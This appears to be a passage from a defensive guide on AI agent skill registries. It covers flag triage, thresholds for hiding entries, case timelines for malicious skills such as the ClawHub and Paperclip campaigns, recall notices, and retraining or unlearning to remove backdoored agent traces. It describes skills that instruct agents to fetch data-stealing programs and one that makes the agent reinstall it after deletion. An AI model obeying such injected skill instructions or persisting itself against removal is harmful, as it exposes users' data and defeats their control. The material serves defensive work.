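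### What to do with a flag

Most registries will receive flags from people as well as programs, and the flags will range from evidence of theft to complaints about wording. Each can go through the same steps:

1. **Triage.** The form asks which version the user had, what happened and what evidence there is. A program groups reports about the same version, and a person decides how urgent they are.
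2. **Temporary hiding.** If the possible harm is serious enough, the registry removes the entry from search and blocks new installs while it investigates. The page states that a review is under way, without calling the author an attacker.
3. **Expert decision.** Someone who knows the subject, and a security specialist if necessary, reproduces the problem and chooses to restore, correct, label or remove the entry.
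4. **Appeal.** The author sees the reasons and can answer them. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision considers the answer.
5. **Notice.** The registry tells people who have the entry what was wrong, which versions it affects and what they should do.

The comparison of losses that ranked skills for review also shows when to hide one. With p, H and B as before (the chance that the entry is bad, the harm per bad use and the benefit per good use), hiding it is better when

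p > B / (B + H).

If a wrong dose does 500 times as much harm as a right one does good, the registry should hide the dose calculator once the probability that it is wrong reaches 0.2%. For an expense skill that does five times as much harm when wrong as good when right, the threshold is 17%. A credible report can easily raise the probability of an error above the first threshold and still leave it below the second.

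Some registries hide entries once they receive a set number of reports. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three reports. This rule could protect users quickly during a wave of attacks, even when no moderators were available, but it also allowed anyone with four accounts to hide a competitor's skill.

Flagging skills after a fixed number of reports makes popular skills more likely to be flagged by mistake. If one user in 1,000 wrongly reports a good skill, the chance of it receiving four or more false reports is about 0.2% with 500 users and 99% with 10,000. Dividing reports by installs would correct this, but attackers could then make their skills harder to flag by inflating the install count.

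Public data on false and hostile flags are scarce, so an operator has to learn from its own decisions. If it records whether it upheld each flag, it can let users with a good flagging record temporarily hide an entry, while flags from new accounts go to triage before anything is hidden. It should not ignore new accounts, because a victim may create one just to report a theft.

The expense skill that emails failed files to its maintainer could go through these steps in a day or two. The registry would hide it because it sends private data without asking. The reviewer would confirm this, and the author could explain that the files were for fixing bugs. If nothing suggested theft, the author could add a permission request and submit a new version. Users of the old version would still need to know that it might have sent their files.

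### How long removal takes

Registries have removed malicious skills quickly after receiving a report, at least in the cases that security companies have described. The skills were often available for much longer before anyone noticed them:

| Case | Before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A skill named "clawhub" on ClawHub | 7,743 downloads, time unknown | Removed the next day |
| The Paperclip copies on skills.sh | Three weeks as malware | Removed within 12 hours of the report |
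| Another malicious skill on a popular registry | Several months, over 250,000 installs | Not stated |
| Two Python packages by the Paperclip attacker | Under two hours and under one hour | Downloads continued until 26 July |

The first case comes from Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, which found that the attacker already had a renamed version of the skill running on the day ClawHub removed the original. A registry that removes an entry should therefore search for others with the same text or web addresses and check the author's other accounts. ClawHub did not always remove malicious skills that quickly, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found eight still on the site. Zenity (2026) announced the third case along with a free service for testing skills.

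The Paperclip copies were malicious for 22 days, and Vercel and GitHub took at most half a day of that to respond. An instant response would have shortened the exposure by only about 2%, while finding the copies a week earlier would have shortened it by almost a third.

The two Python packages are a useful comparison because the same attacker published them at about the same time as the skills. The attacker uploaded them on 13 and 20 July to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. Outside researchers and Amazon's automated inspection service identified them almost at once, while the skills went on trending. Checks on ordinary software may be more mature than checks on skills. The skills were also harder to recognise as malicious because they contained an instruction to fetch the stealing program instead of the program itself, which was in the packages.

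These are all cases that somebody found and chose to publicise. Undetected skills have no removal time, so the true average exposure could be much longer.

### Copies that remain after removal

When a registry deletes a skill, the skill stays on the computers of people who installed it. TechRadar notes that users of the Paperclip copies had to remove them by hand. Even deleting a skill's folder may not be enough. Zenity found one malicious skill that had the agent change its own standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it.

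Copies of an entry can also remain in other projects after the original is fixed or removed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported all 520 affected skills they found to SkillsMP. The site removed all 83 malicious ones, and developers fixed 91.6% of the 107 skills that contained an access key. But keys that developers had deleted from the original projects remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies maintained by other people. One malicious program had spread to 330 files in 70 projects, under 15 skill names.

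Cancelling an exposed key immediately makes every copy useless. For other faults, a registry can search for copies by digest and by similar wording, then contact their maintainers. It cannot change projects on other sites.

Version pinning protects users from unwanted changes. The user's software records the version number and digest of an approved skill and blocks any different file under the same name. Someone who had pinned a Paperclip copy on 5 July would have kept the harmless version. But most of the installs came after 11 July, and pinning would have kept those users on the malicious version.

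Some teams wait a few days before accepting a new version, so others can find problems first. A two-day wait would have let users avoid the Python packages if they had then checked for warnings. It would have done little against skills that went unnoticed for three weeks.

Pinning also delays corrections. If an author fixes a wrong dose in a skill, users who pinned the old version will still get the wrong dose. They need a recall notice, which a registry can deliver without tracking who installed what. The registry publishes a signed list of the digests it has withdrawn, and each user's harness regularly downloads the list and checks the installed skills against it. The harness should stop loading a malicious skill immediately. For an ordinary error, it can show a warning and offer the corrected version, because suddenly disabling a skill could interrupt someone's work.

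A good notice states what users have to do beyond deleting the file. In the Paperclip case, Zenity Labs published the names of the affected skills and packages and the addresses they sent data to. It advised users to treat any computer that had run the malicious program as compromised, and to replace any access keys the program could have read unless they could rule that out.

### Removing data from a trained model

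The most dependable remedy for a faulty demonstration is to remove it from the data and retrain the model from a point before it saw the demonstration. This may take little compute for a small model and a few thousand traces, but it can take an extremely large amount for a large model that learned from the traces early in a long training run.

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. In principle they can return to the last checkpoint before the first bad trace. If N bad traces are spread randomly through a single pass over the data, the first one appears on average

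1 / (N + 1)

of the way through. With one bad trace, that is halfway, so the developer has to repeat half the training. With 40 it is about 2.4% of the way, and almost all of the training has to be repeated. Checkpoints help more if the developer trains on newer or less trusted contributions last.

Another approach is to split the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. With 20 parts, one bad trace affects one model, and the developer retrains only that one. If 40 bad traces are spread at random, they affect on average 1 − (19/20)⁴⁰, or 87%, of the models. If all 40 come from one contributor, putting that person's traces in the same part limits them to one model. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and an agent would have to run all 20 models to choose each action, so the approach is more practical for a small classifier than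 for an agent.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. In one common form, the developer continues training but reverses the objective for the bad traces, which makes the model less likely to repeat the actions recorded in them. Training on good traces as usual at the same time helps preserve the model's other abilities. An unlearning step was effective against backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, whereas further training on clean data alone has often left them in place.

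Developers cannot easily confirm that unlearning has worked, because a model may stop misbehaving on the triggers they test and still respond to a slightly different one. Ideally, they would compare it with a model never trained on the bad traces, but producing that model requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. They can make the comparison on a small model first, although the result may not hold for a larger one.

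Ordinary mistakes are harder to track down than backdoors because they have no trigger. To measure the effect of a group of suspect traces, a developer can train one model with them and another without. The effect of a single trace will usually be smaller than the normal variation between two training runs, so it may make more sense to correct the trace in the next version of the dataset than to retrain a model for it alone.

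The maintainers of a collection can make all of this easier by publishing a list of withdrawn traces for each version, with the reason for each withdrawal. Developers need to record which version they used, or they will not be able to use the list to check whether their model is affected. They should also warn anyone who trained another model on the affected model's outputs, because retraining the first model does not repair the second. Until a replacement is ready, they can block the known harmful action with a monitor like the one Pallakonda and colleagues tested, or withdraw the model if the possible harm is too great.
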